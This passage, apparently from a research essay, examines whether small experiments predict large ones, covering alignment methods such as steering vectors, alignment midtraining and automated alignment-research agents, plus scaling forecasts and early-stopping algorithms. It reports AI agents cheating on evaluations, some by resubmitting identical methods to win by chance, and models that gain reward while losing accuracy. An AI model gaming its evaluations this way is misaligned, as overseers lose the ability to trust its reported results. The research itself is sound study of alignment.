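In early tests, the team trained a steering vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on other questions from the same set rose by 16 points. Putting the same questions and answers in the prompt raised the score by only 4 points, while conventional fine-tuning with a small add-on raised it by 17.8. Even a vector trained on a single question raised it by more than 10 points, and a group inside Google strongly preferred the steered model for its own purposes.

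Then Google updated Gemini 1.5. BiDPO still worked about as well as before, raising the score from 75% to 92.6%, but putting the 256 examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%. Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting. Training on a single question no longer produced a reliable gain. The group inside Google now preferred the model with written instructions, and the team ended the project.

The steering vector had transferred from Llama to a much larger model, but the new version of Gemini was better at learning from examples in its prompt. In hindsight, the team thought the first version had been unusually poor at this, and that noticing it earlier would have saved a lot of time. Steering's advantage came partly from a temporary weakness in the model, and a larger test on the same version would not have revealed this.

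The team also found problems with its measures. One encouraging result, on a test of whether the model could recognise made-up answers, came from a labelling error that had reversed every correct answer. TruthfulQA was also a poor test of truthfulness, because a model may be able to score well by recognising simple patterns in the questions.

Stopping was reasonable. The team had included prompting as a baseline from the start, so it saw the change as soon as it repeated the comparison. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat methods of this kind on AxBench, a later large benchmark for steering. The team remained interested in steering vectors that act only in certain situations, particularly for correcting specific faults.

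### Alignment midtraining

Language models learn from internet text, which contains many stories about AI systems that turn against people. Some researchers worry that models learn to behave like the AI in these stories. *Alignment midtraining* is meant to counter this by adding documents about well-behaved AI late in pretraining, before a model learns to act as an assistant or to reason at length.

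In early 2026, Tice and colleagues reported that training models on stories about well-behaved AI worked in smaller experiments. These models chose the aligned answer to about 75% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 60% for models trained on stories about badly behaved AI.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test from March 2026 with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, which included mathematics, programming and other questions but no safety training.

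The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less similar to the documents.

In ordinary conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples did about equally well on most tests. The first did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, and the second did better on a set of moral dilemmas. In tests where the model had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

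The copy trained on bad examples was essential, because without it OpenAI could easily have reported that the good documents worked. In conversation, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy with none, and sometimes much better. Since stories about misbehaving AI helped about as much as stories about well-behaved AI, the benefit can't have come from the AI in the stories setting a good example. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model.

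This is good evidence that these documents, in this quantity, do little to improve behaviour in realistic situations, but it is weaker evidence against the general idea. The documents contained about 340 million tokens, which may be too few, and OpenAI added them at a late stage because that is easier to try than changing pretraining from the start. It also did only one run of each kind. OpenAI remains interested and proposes trying other kinds of document, such as explanations of the rules a model should follow, and adding them earlier.

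Model size may have had little to do with the result. OpenAI used a different model, added reasoning training and tested it on more realistic tasks. The effect was still visible on the original questions after all the training, so the change of task probably mattered most. If so, Tice and colleagues could have found much of the problem by giving their own models less familiar tests.

### Methods found by AI agents

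In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described a team of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that did alignment research on their own. They studied how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

The measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

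The best possible score is what the strong model gets when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. A second method that the researchers tried on these new tasks recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse.

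The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says this trial used the agents' most effective method. The full report calls it one of the top methods and says it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. So Anthropic may never have tried the 0.97-scoring method on a production model.

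The method that failed uses the strong model's preference between two replies to correct the weak teacher's labels, so it depends on that preference already being fairly clear. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect their prompt was at fault, since it only had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. They also concluded that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. The trial is a reason for caution about whether the methods transfer, but it tested only one method with one way of prompting the model, which is too little to judge the others.

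In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave copies of Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of finding training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

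For each behaviour, the researchers used a leading method to train a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. All ten methods still improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The largest increase was from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model, and the transfer is more impressive because the two models come from different developers. But 14 billion parameters is still small by commercial standards, and the increase is modest compared with the move to Sonnet 4.

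The same study also ran the search directly on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

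This avoids the transfer problem instead of solving it. The agent chose its data by the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and Anthropic trains its released models for many goals beyond these ten. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which the OpenAI experiment gives a reason to check.

### What cheap experiments change

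The agents can test far more ideas than people. In the August study, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, while the agents produced 1,601 methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computer that trained the models, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Each method trained for about half an hour on one graphics processor, so training all 1,601 would have taken a single processor about 33 days.

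The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison wasn't fair, because the people had no chance to test and improve their ideas. But it shows how an idea that does badly at first can get many more attempts. Wen and colleagues write that their agents succeeded with several ideas that the researchers had expected to fail. A researcher with time for only five experiments would probably never have tried them.

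Testing more ideas also produces more false successes. If 150 methods have no effect and random error typically moves each score by about 2 points, the best of them will still appear to gain about 5 points. Agents can exploit this deliberately. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Anthropic expects the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having good ideas to evaluating them reliably.

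Quick experiments on small models help least with ideas that need scale, because an agent will discard a method that fails a half-hour trial on a 2-billion-parameter model, just as a person would. Chen and colleagues see a related problem in studying misbehaviour that appears only when a model works on a task for days, because each trial would take too long to repeat hundreds of times.

Anthropic has released the August system so other developers can use it on their own models, and plans more work on production models.

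### The five ideas compared

None of these disappointing results shows that an idea failed just because the model was bigger, since other things changed too. The second Gemini test used a model that was better at learning from its prompt, OpenAI added reasoning training and more realistic tasks, and the Sonnet 4 trial used different data as well as a different model.

| Idea | Small result | Larger test | Outcome | What the group did next |
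|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Judge's accuracy on digits rose from 59.4% to 88.9% | Training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics | 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% without a critic, but only with short critiques | Called for less restrictive ways to control the critic |
| **Gradient routing** | Separate halves of a network learned different digits | Models of up to 5 billion parameters trained from scratch, 8 billion in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning | Removed most of the targeted knowledge or behaviour, with a less clear result at 32 billion | Moved from removing knowledge to removing reward hacking |
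| **BiDPO steering** | About 15 points gained on a 7-billion-parameter model | Two versions of Gemini 1.5 | Beat prompting on the first version, then lost by 92.6% to 95% | Ended the project |
| **Alignment midtraining** | About 75% aligned answers after good examples and 60% after bad ones | A model the size of o4-mini, with reasoning training | Smaller difference on similar questions, no consistent difference in realistic tasks | Proposed other documents and earlier training |
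| **Automated researchers, April 2026** | Recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for people | One method on Claude Sonnet 4 | Gained 0.5 points, within chance | Two of the researchers took part in the August study |
| **Automated researchers, August 2026** | Reduced ten bad behaviours in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | Models up to 4.7 times larger, and a separate search on an early Claude Opus 4.8 | Gains held on the larger models; the separate search closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model | Released the system and planned more production tests |

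## How well do small experiments predict large ones?

The best evidence comes from comparisons of training data, where the dataset that produces the better small model usually produces the better larger one too. Rankings sometimes reverse, so a researcher learns more from how results change with model size than from any single small result.

### The scaling ladder

A researcher who suspects that her idea needs scale can test it on a *scaling ladder*, a series of experiments of increasing size:

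1. She runs the idea and the baseline at three or more small sizes, tuning both at each size.
2. She fits a curve to each method's results.
3. She extends both curves to the next size and writes down what she expects.
4. She runs both methods at that size.
5. She compares the results with her prediction. If they agree, she adds them to the fit and moves up another size. If they don't, she looks for the reason before spending more.

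In the earlier example, method A was 20%, 15% and 9% behind its baseline at three sizes, each with ten times the computation of the one before. Curves fitted to those results predict a gap of about 5% at the fourth size. If the measured gap is 5%, the researcher has a good reason to continue, even though the method has trailed its baseline at all four sizes. If it is 12%, either the method is improving less than predicted or something went wrong at the larger size, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

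The fourth run is the first check on the curves. The usual formula for a language model's loss has three constants, including one for the loss that scaling can't remove, so it can fit three results perfectly even if luck distorted them. The three smaller runs together use only about 11% as much compute as the fourth.

### Choosing training data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the DCLM competition, in which teams select training text from a web collection of 240 trillion tokens. At each scale, everyone trains the same model in the same way, so differences in the results come from the text. To find out whether teams could compete using small models, the organisers compared the scores of small models with those of 7-billion-parameter models for ten ways of selecting text.

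| Size of small model | Computation, compared with the 7-billion-parameter run | Correlation with the large models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 0.35% | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 4% | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 16% | 0.982 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the small models' scores predicted the large models' scores perfectly. Even the smallest models, which took 26 processor-hours to train compared with 3,700 for the large ones, gave useful predictions. But the correlation may be high mostly because small models can separate bad datasets from good ones. Someone choosing between two good datasets needs to know how often the one that does better with small models also does better with large ones.

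*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well small experiments predict large ones. The team trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points each. They trained the largest size on every dataset, including those that had done badly in small tests, which researchers rarely do because it takes so much computation. All the training took about 820,000 processor-hours.

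The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These models used roughly 2% as much computation as the largest ones. Many of the mistakes were probably between datasets that were nearly equal. At the largest size, scores could vary by up to 2 percentage points between runs on the same data.

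Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several sizes and extrapolating. None of them led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation. How much this counts against the scaling ladder depends on how often the curves cross. A ranking at one size can't predict a crossing, so its success suggests that crossings with large consequences were fairly rare among these datasets. The measured trends often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. A single small ranking would still be a poor test of an idea that needs scale, because it can't show whether the idea will overtake the alternatives at larger sizes.

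How well the small models' results predicted the better dataset depended heavily on the measure used. On two programming benchmarks, the models' accuracy was almost useless as a predictor. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, they picked the right dataset about 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, this measure gave predictions that good with only 0.01% of the largest models' computation. Two mathematics benchmarks stayed almost unpredictable even with this measure.

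Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found something similar in *Small-to-Large Generalization* when they trained models on ten kinds of text and compared the models' losses on six test sets. Ranking the training texts by the losses of 57-million-parameter models gave much the same order as using 760-million-parameter models, with 175 times less computation. On two tasks, small models chose the right answer no more often than random guessing would, but their losses still predicted which training text would suit the large model. With 370 times less computation, the agreement was noticeably weaker on two of the six test sets. Some of the ten texts came from different sources, so they were probably easier to tell apart than two filtered versions of the same web pages.

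### When the ranking reverses

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, describe a case where small tests led to the wrong choice. Suppose a developer has only 100 million tokens of valuable text and must decide how many times to train a model on it. Wang and Kanamori mixed this text with ordinary web pages in a fixed proportion, so more passes also meant longer training.

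On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. In a model only slightly more than twice as large, with 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss. The difference was 0.139 nat, the unit of loss, so the model with 36 passes typically gave the correct next token about 13% less probability.

A second reversal occurred on mathematical text. Sixteen passes beat 8 in a 50-million-parameter model, but 8 beat 16 at 80 million. Wang and Kanamori then compared the two at 520 million parameters, in two experiments with six pairs of runs each. Eight passes did better in all 12 pairs, by about half a nat on average, with half as much training.

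Repeating the small runs would not have prevented this mistake. More runs give a more precise estimate of the gap at the small size, but whether the ranking reverses depends on how each option's loss changes as the model grows. Wang and Kanamori suggest that further training helps, but repeating the same text eventually hurts performance on new text, and that this harm grows faster with model size. They also cite a study with a different design, in which the amount of training grew with the model and larger models did best with slightly more repetition, so larger models do not always need less repetition.

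They propose taking a shortlist to the larger size instead of a single winner. They measured how far each number of passes fell short of the best option at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extended the trend to the larger size, and kept the three options with the smallest predicted shortfall. The shortlist contained the best of seven options at both 200 million and 520 million parameters, for medical papers and for legal cases.

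At 520 million, the best option on the shortlist beat the winner from 80 million by 0.854 nats on the medical papers and 2.492 nats on the legal cases, both very large differences. Keeping the three best options from 80 million would also have been worse, because that ignores how results change with size. All the small runs plus three large ones would use an estimated 65.6% less compute than testing all seven options at 520 million.

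A shortlist also protects against errors in the curve. For the mathematical text, extrapolation ruled out most of the options but didn't always identify the best one. A fitted formula correctly predicted that 8 passes would be best at 80 million parameters, but at 520 million it predicted 4, which did worse than 8.

### Why each size needs its own settings

A ladder is misleading if the settings suit one size better than another, or one method better than its rival. For example, the best learning rate usually changes as a model gets wider. Each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so changing every weight by the same amount has a larger total effect. A learning rate that works well in a small model can therefore make training unstable in a large one, and researchers may wrongly blame the idea they are testing.

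The best settings also depend on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same dataset, the original and one with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the other version did at a slightly higher rate. Developers tune a large model to whichever dataset they choose, so the fair comparison is between the best results that each dataset can give. Researchers often use identical settings for every dataset instead, because this seems fair.

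Tuning every small model separately would take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used less by training the small models with an extremely low learning rate. With such small steps, the result depends mostly on whether the training text moves the model in a direction that also helps on the test text. Larger steps bring in other effects that can reverse the ranking of datasets. Across 23 datasets, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model trained this way had a correlation above 0.95 with those from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The method is for comparing datasets, and their proof covers only a simplified kind of network.

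A more general approach, hyperparameter transfer, aims to find good settings on a small model and convert them for a large one. The best-known version is *maximal update parametrisation*, or muP, introduced by Yang and Hu. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes it as a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rate with a model's width. Under these rules, the best basic settings stay nearly the same as the model gets wider. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives one such rule for the optimiser Muon-Kimi, in which the hidden layers' learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. A model 16 times as wide would therefore use a quarter of the rate in those layers.

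Tuning a small model and converting its settings for a large one can save a lot of money. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that researchers did this with a 40-million-parameter model and a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search for settings cost 7% as much as training the large model.

But muP doesn't cover everything that changes between a small run and a large one. *Towards Guided Descent* warns that batch size, training length and network design choices may not transfer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a lower peak learning rate even when muP handles the change in width, and it adds a separate rule for length. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a rival method, a learning rate tuned on small images transferred well to wider models but worked poorly on a much deeper one trained on ImageNet.

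Even the transfer of learning rates across widths depends on other settings. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that it works well in practice only if the strength of weight decay does not change with the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that muP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay.

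This puts new ideas at a disadvantage. Researchers worked out the transfer rules for standard networks, so the baseline can use them straight away. A researcher whose idea changes the network's design may have to tune it separately at each size or derive new rules.

### Predicting reinforcement learning

Developers also want to predict how far reinforcement learning will improve a model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on this question. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The researchers regularly tested it on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted the results with

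R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited training. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around M.

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the later results followed the curve closely. A power law fitted to the same part of the run gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved everything, so the prediction depends on the choice of curve as well as the data. On a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours also predicted the results up to 45,000.

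These forecasts are impressive, but each extends a single run by a factor of two or three. They show that the first part of a long run can predict the rest, which is different from using a small model to predict a large one. The larger model had a much higher ceiling, 0.710, but Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to predict such differences from model size.

Some early leaders ended up behind. One example involves batch size, the amount of material a model learns from before each update. The last two rows below come from the fitted curves.

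| | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| **Midpoint** | 2,542 hours | 10,909 hours |
| **Share of its eventual gain after 4,000 hours** | 70% | 15% |
| **Ceiling** | 0.610 | 0.645 |

A team that compared the two batch sizes after 4,000 hours would almost certainly have chosen the smaller one. Letting the model write longer answers similarly slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling, so these differences are probably real.

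Khatri and colleagues found that most of the other choices they tested in their final recipe changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling more than the ceiling itself. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements to language models save about the same proportion of computation at every size.

One of the largest effects came from rounding. In this kind of training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model. Small rounding differences make the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for each word, which distorts the updates. MiniMax had found that the problem was worst in the model's final layer and solved it by using more precise numbers there. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to an early version of their recipe, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

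Without the fix, a researcher could easily have concluded that her method had reached its limit. A scaling ladder might not have revealed the mistake, because a fault present at every size can produce a smooth curve that levels off at a low value. The fix made little difference to the finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model but helped again on the larger model, so a team could have removed it after a small test and run into the problem later.

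The forecasts also work only while training remains stable. The early baseline broke down after about 3,500 hours. Khatri and colleagues often traced such failures to answers that exceeded the length limit, and training typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers did so. A rising share of unfinished answers would therefore warn of a breakdown that a curve fitted to earlier results would miss.

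### Limits of forecasting

Researchers have no generally reliable way to make these forecasts. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark published in September, compares ways of choosing small runs and fitting curves to them. It replaces real training with a statistical model trained on thousands of saved results, so researchers can simulate 100 language-model runs in 17 seconds instead of using about 3,500 GPU-hours. Each method uses only small runs to predict the results of runs with 20 times as much computation.

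No combination of methods was best for both language models and models that connect images with text. A search that concentrated on the most promising settings found good ones quickly, but covered too narrow a range to predict the best model size. A popular formula predicted the best size well for language models but failed on the image-and-text models because its rule for estimating computation didn't fit them. A forecast may therefore fail because of the forecasting method rather than the idea.

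A 20-fold increase is also modest compared with the earlier worked example, where the curves crossed only after a 9,000-fold increase. *ScAn-Bench* covers language models of up to 1 billion parameters, and its findings may not hold for much larger ones.

The earliest part of a run is especially unreliable. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when success rates rose quickly and less stable recipes sometimes levelled off too soon. Including those hours made little difference for the most stable run, but a researcher testing a new idea doesn't yet know whether her recipe is stable. Language-model training has a similar phase, when the loss drops sharply before settling into a power law. A trial that ends this early can show that the code works, but it provides little evidence of how the idea will scale.

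Forecasting is hardest when no measure changes smoothly with scale. *ScAn-Bench* compares forecasting methods using only the loss on held-out data, because performance on practical tasks is less predictable. Progress on many alignment goals is even harder to forecast. For example, if small models can't deliberately deceive their users, a researcher testing a way to prevent deception has no trend to extrapolate.

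Gradient routing is a partial exception, because its developers could estimate how much knowledge of a subject remained in models of every size they tested. Other researchers may find similar measures, such as the probability a model assigns to a deceptive answer it doesn't choose.

A measure can change smoothly without tracking what a researcher wants to predict. In Google DeepMind's experiments with debate, a model trained by a judge alone kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. In the reinforcement learning study, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks but kept improving on problems like those in training. So before a researcher extrapolates a curve for deception, she has to check that the probability she is measuring tracks deception, and that it still does in larger models.

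## How should a failed test change the decision to continue?

A failed test counts against an idea only to the extent that bad ideas fail it more often than good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these failure rates with how promising the idea was beforehand to give the probability that it is good. To decide whether to continue, a researcher also has to consider what the idea would be worth if it worked and what resources it would need.

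### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose one idea in ten is *sound*, meaning that it would work at scale if built competently. A sound idea is worth 100 units, an unsound one is worth nothing, and finishing development costs 5 more units. If p is the chance that the idea is sound, continuing gains 100p − 5 units on average, so it is worthwhile as long as p is above 5%. The money already spent makes no difference, because the researcher can't get it back either way.

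After a failure, Bayes' rule gives the new chance as

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

Here s is the share of sound ideas that fail the test, and u is the share of unsound ideas that fail it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are sound. If a toy test has s = 60% and u = 90%, then 60 sound ideas and 810 unsound ones fail it. A failed idea still has a 60 in 870 chance of being sound, or 6.9%.

| Failed test | Sound ideas that fail | Unsound ideas that fail | Chance that a failed idea is sound | Average gain from continuing |
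|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy test | 60% | 90% | 6.9% | +1.9 |
| Large test of an immature version | 70% | 95% | 7.6% | +2.6 |
| Large test of a mature version | 20% | 95% | 2.3% | −2.7 |

Only the failure of the mature version justifies stopping. The large test of the immature version costs far more than the toy test, yet its failure is slightly weaker evidence against the idea, because most sound ideas would also fail while their software is full of bugs. MiniMax's trouble with linear attention was a failure of an immature version. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders was closer to the third row, at least for detecting harmful prompts, since the team had tried extra training and new versions before giving up.

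The share of sound ideas that fail a small test is the hardest number to find. A researcher can estimate it by running her test on methods that already work in large models and counting the failures. Karpathy's miniature vision Transformer, which did worse than the 1989 design on small digits, would count as a failure. Her estimate will probably be too low, because most methods that people built at scale had passed small tests first.

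The decision also depends on how likely the researcher thought the idea was to work before the test, so people who agree on how strong the evidence is can still disagree about whether to continue. Someone who gave the idea a 7% chance would be at 4.8% after the toy version failed and should stop. Someone who gave it 20% would be at exactly 5% after the mature version failed, and a colleague who started higher would carry on.

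A large claimed benefit can justify continuing almost any idea. If a sound idea were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, continuing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 0.5%, and the chance would fall below that only after two independent failures of the mature version. This may be correct for a method that could prevent a catastrophe, but a researcher should therefore estimate the benefit as carefully as the chance of success.

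### When repeated results count

Three independent failures of the immature version would bring the chance down to 4.3%, which is low enough to stop. Two would leave it at 5.7%, which is still too high. Failures are *independent* if one doesn't make another more likely, either among sound ideas or among unsound ones. Failures by three teams that each write their own software come fairly close to this, but running the same faulty program three times counts as only one failure.

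Two independent toy failures would also be enough, at 4.7%. But if a sound idea fails because it needs scale, it will fail every other small test for the same reason, so the researcher learns very little from a second toy failure. She would learn more from a larger test, or one that differs in some other way that matters to the idea.

The same calculation applies to a success. The toy test passes 40% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones, so 40 of the 100 sound ideas and 90 of the 900 unsound ones pass. A success therefore raises the chance that an idea is sound from 10% to 31%. Continuing is now clearly worthwhile, although the idea is still more likely to fail than to work. A second independent success would raise the chance to 64%, and a third to 88%.

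Successes in toy settings are rarely independent. If a method does well on MNIST because every digit is centred on a blank background, it will probably do well on another set of centred digits too, whether or not it would work on photographs. Suppose 95% of the sound ideas that passed the first test also pass the second, as do 90% of the unsound ones. The second success then raises the chance that the idea is sound only from 31% to 32%. Ten more papers on similar datasets would look like a strong record but add almost no evidence.

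In this example, the toy test on its own is useless for deciding about one idea, because the researcher should continue whether the idea passes or fails. A large test of a mature version can change her decision, and she should be willing to spend up to 2.4 units on it before she commits the other 5.

The toy test becomes useful when she has more ideas than she can develop. If she can develop only 130 of the 1,000, choosing those that passed the toy test will give her 40 sound ideas and miss the other 60, while choosing at random will give her only 13 on average.

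### Successive halving

Computer scientists have studied this kind of choice in detail for the narrower problem of finding good training settings, such as the learning rate. One popular algorithm, *successive halving*, trains every candidate a little, drops the worse half, trains the rest more, and repeats until one is left. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) found that it typically reached about the same accuracy as simpler methods ten times as fast.

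If each candidate's error eventually settles at a final value but nobody knows how quickly, nobody can ever confirm or rule out that a candidate is the best one. An algorithm can still rank two candidates safely once each one's current error is sure to differ from its final error by less than half the gap between the two final errors. If the final errors are 10% and 14%, each current error has to be within 2 points of its final value. So it takes longer to compare candidates that improve slowly or end up close together.

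Successive halving drops half the candidates on schedule, including any *slow starter* that looks poor early on but would have finished first. The larger batch size in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning study was a slow starter.

The user also has to choose how many candidates the algorithm starts with. With a fixed budget, more candidates means less training for each before the first cut. Starting with many is better if good candidates do well early, and starting with few is better otherwise, but the user usually doesn't know which is the case.

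### How Hyperband protects slow starters

To deal with this, *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) runs successive halving several times, with different starting numbers of candidates, and calls each run a bracket. In the paper's example, shown in the table, each cut keeps about a third of the candidates, and a full training run is 81 passes through the data.

| Stage | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 | Bracket 3 | Bracket 4 | Bracket 5 |
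|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 81 candidates, 1 pass | 27 candidates, 3 passes | 9 candidates, 9 passes | 6 candidates, 27 passes | 5 candidates, 81 passes |
| **Second** | 27 candidates, 3 passes | 9 candidates, 9 passes | 3 candidates, 27 passes | 2 candidates, 81 passes | |
| **Third** | 9 candidates, 9 passes | 3 candidates, 27 passes | 1 candidate, 81 passes | | |
| **Fourth** | 3 candidates, 27 passes | 1 candidate, 81 passes | | | |
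| **Fifth** | 1 candidate, 81 passes | | | | |

Bracket 1 drops 54 of its 81 candidates after one pass each. Bracket 5 gives all five of its candidates the full 81 passes. If each stage restarts training from scratch, each bracket takes 405 passes in total. Training all 81 candidates for the full 81 passes would take 6,561.

Each bracket draws new candidates at random, so Hyperband gives slow starters some protection as a group but doesn't guarantee that any particular one will survive. Suppose a tenth of all candidates are slow starters that take the lead after 20 passes. Brackets 4 and 5 make no cuts before then, and with 11 candidates between them they have a 69% chance of including at least one. The protection is weak when slow starters are rare. If only one candidate in a hundred is a slow starter, the chance falls to about 10%.

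Running five brackets for protection takes about five times as much computation as running only the best one, which the user would have to know in advance. In an experiment with a small digit-reading network, Hyperband did nearly as well as the best bracket, which was the second most aggressive. But on two other image datasets, Li and colleagues got by far the best results by repeating the most aggressive bracket, so running the less aggressive ones as well made the results worse.

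### How often early cuts go wrong

Discarding models early often does little harm when the goal is to choose settings. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) examines an extreme policy, judging neural networks after one pass through the data. It found that this worked surprisingly well because, on every benchmark, some of the best models were already among the leaders by then. But the final results were sometimes significantly worse than with methods that discard models later.

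This is less reassuring for a researcher with a single idea. Someone choosing settings needs only one good candidate, so losing the slow starters doesn't matter if some fast starters finish equally well. But if the researcher's idea is a slow starter, the success of someone else's idea doesn't make up for dropping it unless the two ideas do the same job.

Cutting candidates early can also do worse than choosing at random. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how standard classification methods improve with more training examples. They then used successive halving to choose among five methods whose curves often cross. When the first cut came after 16 examples, the algorithm missed both the best and the second-best method in about 80% of cases, compared with 60% for picking one of the five at random.

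Successive halving did much better when the first cut came at 59 examples. Yan and colleagues chose these methods because their curves cross. For five others whose curves rarely cross, the algorithm almost always found the best or second-best method. The datasets are tables like those used in business and medicine, so the figures don't apply to language models. But the experiment shows that delaying the first cut slightly can improve the results a lot if most of the crossings happen early.

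A more sophisticated method is to predict each candidate's final result and drop those with the worst predictions. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tested this on models that predict clicks on advertisements. They repeatedly sampled 256 training runs and compared cuts based on predicted results with cuts based on current ones. The predictive method was competitive, but it first required data from some complete training runs, which took a lot of compute.

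Lin and colleagues got better results by spending the same computation on more finalists. When they kept at least 32 of the 256 candidates to the end, ordinary successive halving found the best one in all 100 trials. This agrees with Wang and Kanamori's advice to take a shortlist to the larger size. The better choice may be different for a researcher who already has complete runs from earlier projects, because the predictions then need little extra computation.

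*Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes a version closer to the Bayesian example. The method starts with a belief about each candidate, updates it after each round, and keeps the half with the highest expected performance. A candidate with a poor early score can survive if there was good reason to expect more from it. But researchers tend to have high expectations of their own ideas, so reasoning this way could lead them to keep a weak idea too long.

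### Better tests or more candidates?

Drug companies have a similar problem on a much larger scale. They screen huge numbers of molecules with cheap laboratory tests, then test the best ones in animals and a few in people. Their tools have improved enormously. For example, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

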